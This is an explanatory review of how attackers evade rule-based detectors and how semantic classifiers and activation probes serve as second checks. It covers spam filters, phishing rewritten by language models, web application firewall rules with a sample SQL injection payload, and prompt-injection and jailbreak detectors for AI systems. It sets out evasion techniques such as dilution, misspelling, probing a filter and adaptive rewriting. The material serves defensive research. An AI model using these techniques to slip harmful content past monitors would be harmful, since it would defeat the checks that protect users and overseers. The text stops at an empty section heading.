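# Evading Rule-Based Detectors, and Semantic Classification as a Second Check

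## How rule-based and semantic detectors work, and how they are measured

A rule-based detector is a program that flags content by fixed, inspectable features, such as particular words, patterns of characters or structures in code. Spam filters and web firewalls rely on such detectors, as do many scanners that screen inputs to AI systems. For example, a simple office mail filter might hold back every message containing the words "free lunch". It would stop "There is free lunch in the kitchen at noon" but deliver "The kitchen is serving food at noon and nobody has to pay", even though the two messages mean essentially the same thing.

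When the content is harmful, security researchers call this evasion. The writer changes the form to get past a detector but keeps the effect. The obvious remedy is a second check by a semantic classifier, a trained model, often a language model, that judges what content means or what it is for. A decent one should recognise the lunch in both sentences. Does it still do so when the writer is trying to evade it? How much does it cost to run, and how many false alarms and how much delay does it add?

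### Rules: match, add up, compare

A rule-based detector usually starts by normalising its input, which means converting variant text to one standard form. This helps undo obfuscation, the disguising of text or code by encoding, misspelling or restructuring it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The program converts variant Unicode characters to plain ones, collapses extra spaces, and decodes text in Base64 or URL encoding, two ways of representing ordinary characters with other characters. Without some such step, a double space between "free" and "lunch" would get a message past the office filter.

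The program then compares the standardised text with each of its rules. A rule can be a plain phrase or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. One rule in the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a public set of rules for web application firewalls, tests whether the header that gives a request's length contains anything other than digits, regardless of the request's purpose.

Some detectors flag an item on any single match, while others add up points. Under the scheme in CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a matching rule adds 5 points if its severity is "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice". The firewall refuses a request whose total reaches the threshold, which is 5 by default, so one critical match is enough, as is a warning plus a notice. SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, scores e-mail the same way. Its default threshold is also 5, which Apache SpamAssassin's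 *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls "quite aggressive". Its scores can also be negative, according to the program's manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, so signs that a message is legitimate can cancel signs that it is spam.

Raising the threshold weakens detection of some attacks more than others. More than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands into a web request), so a real attack of that kind easily scores 15 or 20 points. A rare protocol attack may match only one rule and score 5. An administrator who raises the threshold to 7 to reduce false alarms will still block the SQL injection but will unknowingly let the protocol attack through.

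People accept these drawbacks because rules are fast and need little computing power. Ahmed and colleagues measured a median of 2.1 milliseconds for pattern matching, against 18.4 for the small semantic classifier beside it. Rules also give the same verdict each time they get the same input, and a person can check why. When a CRS rule matches, the firewall typically logs the rule's number, the data that matched and the address requested, so an administrator can find and fix a rule that blocked a legitimate customer. A language model can also give reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

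### Three ways to judge meaning

The most common semantic classifier is a small text model trained on examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Training adjusts the model until its score, a number between 0 and 1, separates the two groups. The classifier then labels a new input by comparing the input's score with a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier that first converts the input to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then scores the embedding.

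The cheapest trained models are barely semantic. They count words or short runs of characters and learn a weight for each, so they capture meaning only as far as word choice reveals it. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, priced one such model at $0.17 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for a language model of about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned for the same job.

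An operator who wants to avoid training a model can instead give a general language model the content and a fixed instruction that describes what to look for, then read the verdict from its reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind with three sizes of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tried eight other wordings of the instruction and saw no significant improvement. Checking every request can double the cost of the service if the checking model is as capable as the model it protects. A language model that reads hostile text can also be attacked through that text. Ahmed and colleagues report this problem with an earlier defence that had a second model paraphrase the input.

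The third kind of classifier never reads the text directly. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or a piece of one). An activation probe is a small model that someone has trained on those numbers. The simplest probe learns one list of weights, w. For a prompt whose n tokens have activations x₁ to xₙ, it computes the average

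(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and flags the prompt if the result passes a threshold. Because the protected model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Kramár and colleagues put their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. Averaging has a plain weakness, however: one harmful passage in a very long prompt barely moves the result. They therefore also built probes that take the highest-scoring token in place of the average.

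A probe is also specific to one version of one model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) stresses. Developers routinely fine-tune and compress their models, and either change can shift the activations. The earlier studies mostly tested each probe on the same version that had supplied its training data. A text classifier does not have this problem.

### What the attacker knows

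The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For evading a detector, there are roughly three levels of knowledge. A writer who knows nothing about the detector has to send the message without knowing whether it will pass. A writer with query access can submit several versions and see which ones arrive; three or four test e-mails would show what the office filter blocks. A writer who has read the rules can word the message to avoid them without testing.

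The usual jargon does not clearly separate the first two grades. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explains that a white-box attacker has full knowledge of a system and a black-box attacker has little or none, but a black-box attacker may still query the system like any member of the public. A "black-box" test can therefore mean one blind attempt or a million automated ones. Vassilev's slides on the NIST taxonomy are clearer because they list query access as a capability, separate from knowledge.

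Security engineers generally assume that attackers know how a system works. The idea goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out the principle of open design. Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* words this principle as "The design should not be secret." Designs leak when staff leave or software ships to thousands of customers, and attackers can work out the rest through patient probing, usually without the defender finding out. A lock can stay secure after its design is published because its key is secret and easy to change, but a word filter has no key. Once its rules are known, a writer can check every draft against them privately, so a fair test has to give the attacker the rules and measure the protection that remains.

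The makers of the best-known rule sets publish them. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* carries an open licence, and any spammer can read it. Software that runs on other people's mail servers could hardly keep its rules hidden, and publishing them allows outside scrutiny. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 6629*, a public complaint, a user objects that single rules worth 3 points or more were hitting legitimate mail "way too hard" on servers with a threshold of 5, and asks for a cap on what any one rule may add. If the rules had been secret, the user would have known only that legitimate mail was going missing. Someone suggests raising the threshold, which the user calls a band-aid.

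### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful items that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. People often confuse precision with recall.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful before screening. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

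| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flagged messages, 95 are harmful: a precision of about 1.9%. A human reviewer would open more than fifty messages for each real find. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

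Perfect recall would add only five finds and barely raise precision, to just under 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.1%.

If half of the messages were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Harmful messages are similarly common in many published test sets. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions a language model's operator has given it. In its main test, 53% of the prompts are attacks. F1, a common summary score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). One test set in Majhi and colleagues is 97% malicious, and they point out that a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.985 on it. Precision and F1 therefore mean little unless the reader knows what share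 of the test set was harmful.

The false-positive rate can also mislead, because it depends on which harmless items are in the test. Shire and Kim wrote a simple detector from keywords and regular expressions. On the main test, it flagged 3.5% of the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. On a second set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects, it flagged 337, or 22.9%. They built the detector as a minimal baseline, so its low recall is weak evidence about how a rule set that a team maintains for years would perform. The false alarms are better evidence, because people who write about attacks use many of the same words that appear in attacks.

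Trained models did worse on those prompts. The best model that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test and flagged only about 1% of the ordinary harmless prompts there, but it flagged 38% of the difficult ones. They suspect that the model had learned words and sentence shapes that tend to accompany attacks, which would mean it relied less on meaning than the term "semantic" suggests, but they have not tested this explanation. They tried the full range of thresholds on each of their three trained models, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false alarms to 10% on the difficult prompts from public sources. Because they chose these prompts to be hard, the 38% figure does not predict the false alarm rate in everyday traffic, but it is a fair warning for a service whose users are security engineers.

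Changing a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the best setting depends on what happens to flagged items. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a setting with far fewer false positives than misses, since most people mind losing a legitimate email much more than receiving spam. The SpamAssassin manual advises against deleting flagged mail automatically, because "your users will complain", and says anyone who does so anyway should delete only mail that scores 15 or more. Even when setting thresholds for cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false positives on unrelated traffic.

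An operator can combine rules with a semantic classifier in three ways. In a gate, the classifier receives only what the rules have flagged. In parallel review, the classifier also receives what the rules have passed, and either stage can flag an item, as in the chatbot framework of Ahmed and colleagues. In uncertainty routing, only items that the first stage scores as doubtful go on to the next. In the system of Kramár and colleagues, these are prompts whose probe score falls between two thresholds. The choice matters for evasion because, behind a gate, the reworded lunch message never reaches the classifier.

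### Fixed samples and adaptive attackers

Most published figures for evasion come from fixed samples. Researchers disguise a set of attacks once, run the detector on them and report the recall. Shire and Kim did this with 405 attacks that used digits in place of letters, lookalike characters or invisible characters, and their best model flagged 98.7%. However, the model's training data included the same types of disguise, and the attacker in the study got no feedback and never tried again. The result shows that a model can learn to detect familiar disguises, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the model would detect new ones.

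An adaptive attacker knows or probes the detector and rewrites the content until it passes. Against such an attacker, a detector should be measured by how often the attacker succeeds within a limited number of attempts. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, which usually helps the attacker, who can learn from each failure. Rules also give the same result every time, which is convenient for the administrator but lets an attacker reuse a version that passed until somebody changes the rules.

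Papers sometimes test a different attacker from the one they describe. Ahmed and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the system automatically without limit, but their experiment runs 284 fixed attack samples, one message at a time. They concede that someone who knew their patterns and thresholds could write attacks that evade both. Even among the fixed samples, 32 attacks succeeded against their full system, and 12 of those used new phrasings that matched no pattern and scored too low for the semantic classifier to flag.

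Kramár and colleagues measured misses separately on existing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and on attacks from automated red teaming, in which a program searches for new jailbreaks. They left both out of the training data. Their probes matched the overall error of classifiers that need much more compute, and Google has deployed such probes with Gemini, but the researchers concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

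## Spam and social media filters: how writers adapt to known word rules

Email spam shows the ways around a word rule in their simplest form. Suppose a filter adds up points, as SpamAssassin does, and flags any message that reaches 5. "Winner", "free" and "prize" add 2 points each, and "click here" adds 1. "Agenda", "minutes" and "committee", which appear mostly in office mail, subtract 1 each. A sender who has read this list starts with "You are a winner! Click here to claim your free prize." The message scores 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the filter flags it. The sender can then change the message in five ways.

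| Change | New version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | You are a winner! Click here to claim your complimentary reward. | 3 |
| Misspelling | You are a w1nner! Click here to claim your fr3e prize. | 3 |
| Splitting | You are a w i n n e r! Click here to claim your free p-r-i-z-e. | 3 |
| Dilution | The original, plus: The committee will circulate the agenda and minutes. | 4 |
| Plain restatement | Your name came up in our draw. Follow the link and we will send you a television at no charge. | 0 |

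Normalisation undoes the misspelling and the splitting by turning digits back into the letters they resemble and closing the gaps between single letters. This restores the original words and the score of 7 without any analysis of the message's meaning. However, someone has to anticipate each disguise, and a poorly written program will also corrupt part numbers and people's initials.

Replacing "free" with "complimentary" or "prize" with "reward" is harder to catch than misspelling, because the substitutes are ordinary, correctly spelled words. A filter could use a thesaurus to match them to the originals, but hotels also write "complimentary" in legitimate mail. Retraining is the more common solution. A filter that derives its scores from reported mail will count both words toward a message's spam score once users have reported enough of the new messages, but those messages will get through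 until then.

Dilution leaves every suspicious word in place and adds innocent ones to outweigh them. Retraining also helps against this, since office words count less in a message's favor once enough spam contains them. Context helps too, because the committee's minutes have nothing to do with the prize. A filter that scored each sentence separately would still give "Click here to claim your free prize" 5 points.

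Plain restatement is the one change that normalisation cannot undo, because the restated message already uses ordinary words, correctly spelled and in the usual order. To match it to "free prize", a program would have to recognise that a television at no charge is a free prize, which means judging what the sentence says. The administrator could add "draw", "link" and "no charge" to the list, but that would block the school raffle, and the sender would still have hundreds of other wordings. Retraining teaches the filter a wording only after people have reported it, so the filter can learn little from a sender who never repeats one.

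A semantic classifier may interpret the text correctly and still be unable to tell whether the message is spam. The organizers of the school raffle could truthfully send the restated message word for word. Their message would differ from the spam in who sent it and where the link leads, and a classifier that receives only the text doesn't have that information.

### A game between filter and sender

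By the early 2000s many spam filters took their points from data. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and gives the word the weight

log( P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ).

Words more common in spam get positive weights, and the rest get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds a constant for the overall share of spam, and compares the total with a threshold. It works like the toy filter, except that its points are learned, and the same five changes work on it.

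*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the contest between spammers and filter designers as a game. Its filter and figures are now out of date, but its account of the incentives still applies.

The filter's owner gains from each correct verdict, loses from each error, and may have to pay to measure a feature. Reading the words of an email costs almost nothing, but a measurement in counter-terrorism can require many staff. The sender gains when spam gets through, but every change to the message has a cost, because a changed message may sell less. The sender's best plan is therefore to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the score under the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the delivered message will earn.

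In the toy filter, suppose every change to the message costs the sender 1. The sender does best to replace two of the 2-point words, for a total of 2. If the spam words sell so well that losing any one of them costs 3, adding three office words at 1 each is cheaper. If a delivered message then earns less than 3, the sender does better to leave the message unchanged.

Then the filter's owner moves. An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how often spam looks like the message in hand. Dalvi and colleagues replaced that with an estimate of how often spam would look like this after the sender's best move:

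P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every original message x that the sender would send out as x′. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The sender gained 20 points for each delivered spam message but lost 1 for each word added or replaced, or 0.1 for each character added. The sender could therefore change up to 20 words or add up to 200 characters without a net loss. The replacement words came from WordNet, a database of synonyms. The figures below are for the mildest of three penalties on false alarms, which counted one blocked legitimate message as ten missed spam messages.

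| Sender's move | Spam missed by ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by filter that expects the move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty innocent words to spam cut the ordinary filter's recall from about 80% to zero. A new filter designed in response restored recall almost exactly and never blocked more than one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. Against synonym substitution, the tactic closest to restatement, the new filter still missed about a third of the spam. With the harshest penalty on false alarms, it missed 229 messages, nearly half.

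The recovery also depends on the generous assumptions that each player knows the other's costs, that the sender knows the filter's weights, and that the sender does not expect the owner to adjust the filter in response. Oddly, the new filter treats a blatant spam message as legitimate if a sender could profitably disguise it, because the formula is based on the assumption that nobody would send such a message undisguised. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this helped to reduce false alarms. However, the filter would also deliver the original prize message if a sender left it unedited.

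When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter's owner keep responding to each other, with the spammer adding words each time, the two never reached a stable outcome. The spammer added the words that the filter weighted as most innocent, and retraining the filter removed those weights. The spammer then switched to other words, and the filter went back to treating the first set as innocent. The owner's payoff swung between two values. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, because opponents are resourceful and unpredictable.

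### How many innocent words does it take?

A real sender seldom knows a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), studied what a sender could learn by probing the filter. For filters that add up weights, they found efficient ways to learn enough to attack the filter.

The same year, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how effectively dilution alone could get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. One filter was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, now better known as logistic regression, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that 10% of the legitimate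 mail counted as spam, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labeling errors.

The researchers measured how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already used so many of them that a random word was more likely to count as a sign of spam. The most common everyday English words did work, but the spammer had to add between 850 and 2,100 of them.

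The best blind method was to choose words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. With Reuters news articles as the ordinary text, 112 such words were enough against a naive Bayes filter. With old Usenet discussion posts, 149 were enough against a maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek estimated these numbers from the filters' weights, not by counting mail that actually arrived.

A sender who could submit test messages needed to add only 30 words to get spam past either filter, about a fifth as many as the best guessing method required. To find these words, the sender starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. Adding a single innocent word is usually enough to make this borderline message pass again, so the sender can test dictionary words on it one by one.

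A spam filter's accuracy on unaltered mail is a poor guide to how well it catches mail altered to evade it. At the same false-positive rate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but its weights were easier to exploit. By itself, the word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

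In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was effective, especially if they duplicated the newest examples to give them more weight. But retraining can also raise a filter's false-positive rate. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which this happened because misleading words in spam biased the filter towards treating messages as spam. The experimenters proposed that filters ignore common words, or treat as neutral any word that an attacker could easily guess to be part of a user's vocabulary. The filter would then rely on words peculiar to one person's mail, such as the names of colleagues or an obscure hobby, which attackers would find harder to learn than a word list that everyone shares.

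### Phishing that a language model has rewritten

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. In the terms of the 2004 game, a language model lets the sender reword these messages with little effort. It rewrites the whole message fluently, so the sender no longer has to swap words one at a time from a synonym list and hope the result still reads well.

In their survey *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested ten existing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. They used each detector as released, without further training. Nine of the ten did worse on phishing sets produced by language models than on human-written sets. The comparison is weak, as they stress, because the sets differ in more than authorship.

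A second, better controlled test applied different rewriting methods to the same 1,600 phishing messages. One method mainly replaces words with synonyms. Another lets the language model rewrite fairly freely, as long as names and similar details stay consistent. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which account for both false positives and false negatives. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

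| Detector | Synonym replacement | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic, language model) | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 (industrial) | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM (academic, language model) | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin (industrial, rules) | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost (academic, writing style) | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The other five detectors scored below 0.25 on both versions. No family of detectors kept its accuracy in this test. Under free rewriting, the two best lost about a third of their score and ScamLLM lost nearly all of its score, although its makers designed it to screen prompts for a language model rather than finished emails. SpamAssassin's score rose almost to the level of the two best. This is only modest evidence in favour of the old rules, because SpamAssassin did poorly when the rewriting only swapped synonyms.

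Detection also depends on which model writes the phishing. With the same prompts and procedure, SecureNet scored 0.64 on phishing from Llama and 0.19 on phishing from Claude. It flagged only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote. XGBoost, which classifies by style, flagged 87.8% of it, but its overall score there was only 0.20, which suggests many false alarms. An operator who tests a detector against one language model therefore learns little about how it will perform against another.

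Chen and colleagues compared phishing that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with phishing that only SecureNet caught. Across five text generators, urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points rarer in the messages that PhishingV3 missed. Mentions of logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points rarer, and requests to submit information were 17 to 28 points rarer. A chatty tone made no significant difference. Free rewriting produced the same pattern. These detectors seem to rely heavily on stock phrases such as "verify your account", much as Shire and Kim suspected their own prompt-injection models did. The evidence is correlational, however, and Chen and colleagues do not claim causation.

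Legitimate mail is changing too. A trained model scored how strongly each message relied on persuasive devices such as authority, scarcity and friendliness. In human-written mail, phishing scored clearly higher than legitimate messages. In mail written by language models, most of that gap disappeared because the legitimate messages had become more ingratiating as well. Their friendliness scores had risen even more than those of the phishing messages. A detector that treated persuasive language as a warning sign would now flag a lot of ordinary business correspondence.

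These results don show whether the rewritten messages still fool readers. A message that no longer presses the reader to log in at once may evade more detectors but also deceive fewer people. Chen and colleagues note that research on generated phishing mostly checks whether the text looks plausible and seldom measures clicks, disclosures or payments. Without those measurements, nobody can say how much a sender gains by evading a detector.

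They also describe a more promising design that was not part of their ten-detector test. Language models first identify signs of social engineering in an email, and a simple classifier then judges the message from those signs. Although trained only on traditional phishing and legitimate mail, the classifier also worked on phishing written by language models, which has a quite different style. This is closer to what a second check on meaning should do.

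### What spelling correction recovers

Writers still misspell and split words to evade filters, and the old remedy of normalising the text still works well against these tricks. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, trained phishing detectors with and without two extra normalisation steps. One corrects spelling, changing at most two characters per word, and the other separates words that have run together, such as "travelagency".

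They then attacked about 500 phishing emails with programs that misspell words until the detector lets the message pass. One of these, DeepWordBug, turns "account locked" into "acc0unt l0cked". It succeeded in about 97% of attempts against logistic regression, whether or not the training mail had gone through the extra steps. Kulal and colleagues then normalised the successful messages and classified them again. The detector caught 67 of 423 with basic clean-up alone, and 406 of 431 (94%) with spelling correction and word splitting.

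Another program, TextBugger, altered more than half of the words in the messages it got through. On these messages, the extra steps raised logistic regression's recovery rate from 36% to only 56%. The steps also did not always help. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, recovered 85% of the DeepWordBug messages without them and 78% with them.

These attackers adapted to the classifier without knowing about the spelling corrector, which was added after they had finished. A sender who knew about it could run each draft through the same corrector and keep the misspellings it doesn't fix. The 94% was measured on a fixed sample and is therefore probably optimistic.

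The extra steps also affected ordinary mail. Kulal and colleagues conclude that the steps consistently improve detection, but their results are mixed. On later emails not used in training, F1 rose for nine of the fifteen combinations of model and word representation and fell for six. The best detector without the extra steps had an F1 of 86.6%, and the best with them had 84.4%. Both used a small neural network. The extra steps raised its recall from 90% to 93%, but they also raised its false alarms from about 800 to about 1,240 out of 22,458 legitimate emails, by calculation from the published rates. Those emails all came from one company, Enron, in 2001 and 2002, so the rates may not apply to email today.

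Kulal and colleagues also tested 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The extra steps raised recall for nine of the fifteen combinations and lowered it for six. The exact split means little with so few emails, but a weak effect is to be expected because a spelling corrector changes almost nothing in a message without misspellings.

### Coded words on social media

Social media users who avoid word rules are often not spammers. They invent "algospeak", such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex", to get their posts past automatic moderation. Some want to hide abuse, while others are writing about sexual health or a relative's suicide and think a filter would wrongly hide the post. Users who cannot see the rules have to guess them, so a coded word can spread even where no rule bans the original. Much of this content is harmless, so it would be unfair to call all of it evasion.

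Algospeak replaces filtered words with invented ones. Normalisation might link "seggs" to "sex" by its sound, but "unalive" is not a disguised spelling of another word. A platform can add "unalive" to its list once the word becomes common, but the filter will then block posts by bereaved people as well as abusers. A language model should have a better chance of understanding a new word, because the rest of the sentence often reveals its meaning. It loses this advantage when a small group uses its code words in bland sentences.

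Reclaimed slurs and dialect pose the opposite problem from evasion, because the same words can carry different meanings. A rule that matches a slur when a stranger uses it as an insult also matches it when friends within a group use it as a greeting. A phrase that is ordinary in one dialect can match a rule written by speakers of another. Changing the word list cannot separate two uses of an identical string. A semantic classifier could if it had information about who was speaking to whom, but the post alone may not provide that. If the people who labeled its training examples misread the dialect, the classifier will tend to repeat their mistake. A small community may bear most of the errors, which an overall false-positive rate can hide, so a platform has to measure the rate for each community separately.

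## Web application firewalls: published rules against language models on the same requests

A web application firewall inspects each request to a website before the website's software receives it, and blocks requests that look like attacks. It protects a program, whereas a spam filter protects a human reader, who can understand an offer in almost any wording.

Suppose a library's website lets borrowers look up their loans. The program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command for its database, in the query language SQL:

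`SELECT * FROM loans WHERE name = 'Ada'`

A visitor who types `Ada' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's loans. This is a standard example of SQL injection. The library's programmer can prevent it by keeping input separate from commands, but many programmers have not done so, and a firewall gives their sites some protection. Firewalls also check for similar attacks on other interpreters, such as scripts meant for another visitor's browser or file paths that lead outside the permitted folder.

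### From request to score

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) consists mostly of regular expressions and runs inside a firewall engine, often the open-source ModSecurity. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) counts 319 rules in version 4.0.0, 62 of them for SQL injection. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare use the set in commercial firewalls.

The engine checks the request's headers and then its body, after any decoding that a rule requires. It normally compares the total score with the threshold only after the rules for both have run. It then scores the website's reply separately, with a default threshold of 4. An administrator can have the engine decide right after checking the headers, which saves work, but CRS warns that this hides alerts because the engine never inspects the body of a request it has already refused.

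Administrators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the level below. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for everyone and says its rules "hardly ever trigger a false alarm". Level 2 is for a shop that holds customer data, level 3 for online banking, and level 4 for the "crown jewels".

Stricter levels require more work, because somebody has to write an exception for each recurring false alarm that switches off a rule for a particular page or field. At level 4 this can take many weeks, and OWASP CRS warns that an owner who skips it may end up disabling the rules altogether. A safer method is to run the stricter rules for a while without counting their points, and write the exceptions before the rules can block anyone.

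netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* gives an idea of what triggers these alarms. Its author needed false alarms for an exercise, but version 3.3 produced few at its default settings. He therefore set the firewall to level 4, published some articles about SQL injection on a test site, and read them in his browser.

### A private copy of the firewall

Because CRS is public, an attacker can run the same firewall locally and read each request's exact score. The score shows whether an edit brought a request closer to passing, even if the firewall still blocked it.

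Floris and colleagues measured how much this helps. They used WAF-A-MoLE, a program that makes random edits designed to leave the effect of SQL code unchanged, such as switching letter case or inserting comments. It keeps the edits that lower the firewall's score and may query the firewall up to 2,000 times. The researchers enabled only the SQL injection rules, and for each level they report recall at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests. These are the results on the dataset whose harmless requests came from real-world traffic:

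| Paranoia level | Recall, original attacks | Recall, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 31.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 30.9% |

Stricter levels did worse here because their extra rules also matched harmless requests, so the threshold had to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. An administrator who leaves the threshold at 5 will catch more attacks at the higher levels but also block more customers. On a second dataset, level 2 did best, and its recall fell from 66.8% to 45.9%. The harmless items in that dataset were also SQL queries, which is a harder test than most websites would present.

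The default points wasted much of the useful information in the rules. Floris and colleagues kept the 62 rules but trained a linear model to set how many points each one adds, capping the weight of any single rule. With all four levels enabled, this model caught 99.5% of the original attacks in the first dataset and 98.3% of attacks rewritten specifically against it, again with 1% false alarms.

With the cap alone, recall on rewritten attacks in the harder dataset was only 58.7%. Adding rewritten attacks to the training data raised it to 81.8%. Floris and colleagues examined a similar linear model to see why such training works. WAF-A-MoLE could make more than a third of the rules match less often, so training moved weight to rules that its edits did not affect or that they set off. An administrator can copy a linear model's learned weights into CRS. However, the training and test attacks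 used the same seven kinds of edit, so an attacker who uses a different kind might do better.

### The same 249 requests

In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared CRS directly with language models. Their benchmark, PayloadSemBench, is a collection of payloads, the parts of requests that carry an attack. The detection test used two practice applications with deliberate security holes. Of its 249 requests, 117 were attacks that could succeed against those applications, 57 looked like attacks but could not succeed, and 75 were harmless. CRS ran at level 1 with its default threshold of 5.

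| Detector | Attacks caught (of 117) | False alarms (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| CRS, level 1 | 113 (96.6%) | 15 (20%) |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 (98.3%) | 30 (40%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 (95.7%) | 23 (31%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 (95.7%) | 21 (28%) |
| Kimi K3 | 111 (94.9%) | 23 (31%) |

The rules and the models caught nearly the same number of attacks, and the rules raised fewer false alarms. Burp Suite, a tool for security testers, caught 104 attacks with no false alarms. ZAP, another such tool, caught 90 and flagged 56 of the harmless requests.

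None of the five detectors in the table could safely block traffic at these rates. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1 in 200 CRS alarms and 1 in 300 Qwen alarms would be correct. CRS had a false-positive rate of 20% at a level whose rules are supposed to cause almost no false alarms, which suggests that the harmless requests were unusually difficult. Sun and colleagues wrote the harmless requests in their main benchmark by hand, to cover 23 business situations. The detection test included only 75 such requests, so the 95% confidence interval for CRS's false-positive rate is 12.5% to 30.4%, and even its lead over Qwen is uncertain.

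CRS received only the request, but the models' prompt also named the practice application, the field that carried the payload and the type of attack. These hints probably raised the models' recall, and may also have made them more likely to flag harmless requests.

The original payloads came from two public collections that rule writers and model developers could both have used, and nobody rewrote a request after a detector had blocked it. In the tests by Floris and colleagues, such rewriting cut the recall of level 1 by a third or more, so the 96.6% is a poor guide to how CRS would perform against a persistent attacker. The effect on the models' recall is unknown. Sun and colleagues also did not test the stricter levels, though these could have caught at most four more of the attacks.

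CRS also flagged 45 of the 57 requests that looked like attacks but could not succeed. Most website owners would probably want these alarms, because blocking the library trick does no harm even when the page handles input safely, although the alert may waste an analyst's time. Neither a rule nor a language model can determine from the request alone whether an attack can succeed, because that depends on the application's code.

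The website's reply can provide some of the missing evidence. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) describes a system, still in development at the time, that notes a suspicious request and then inspects the reply. An error page probably means the attack failed, but if the website returns a list of usernames, the system reports a successful attack.

### Describing an attack and still missing it

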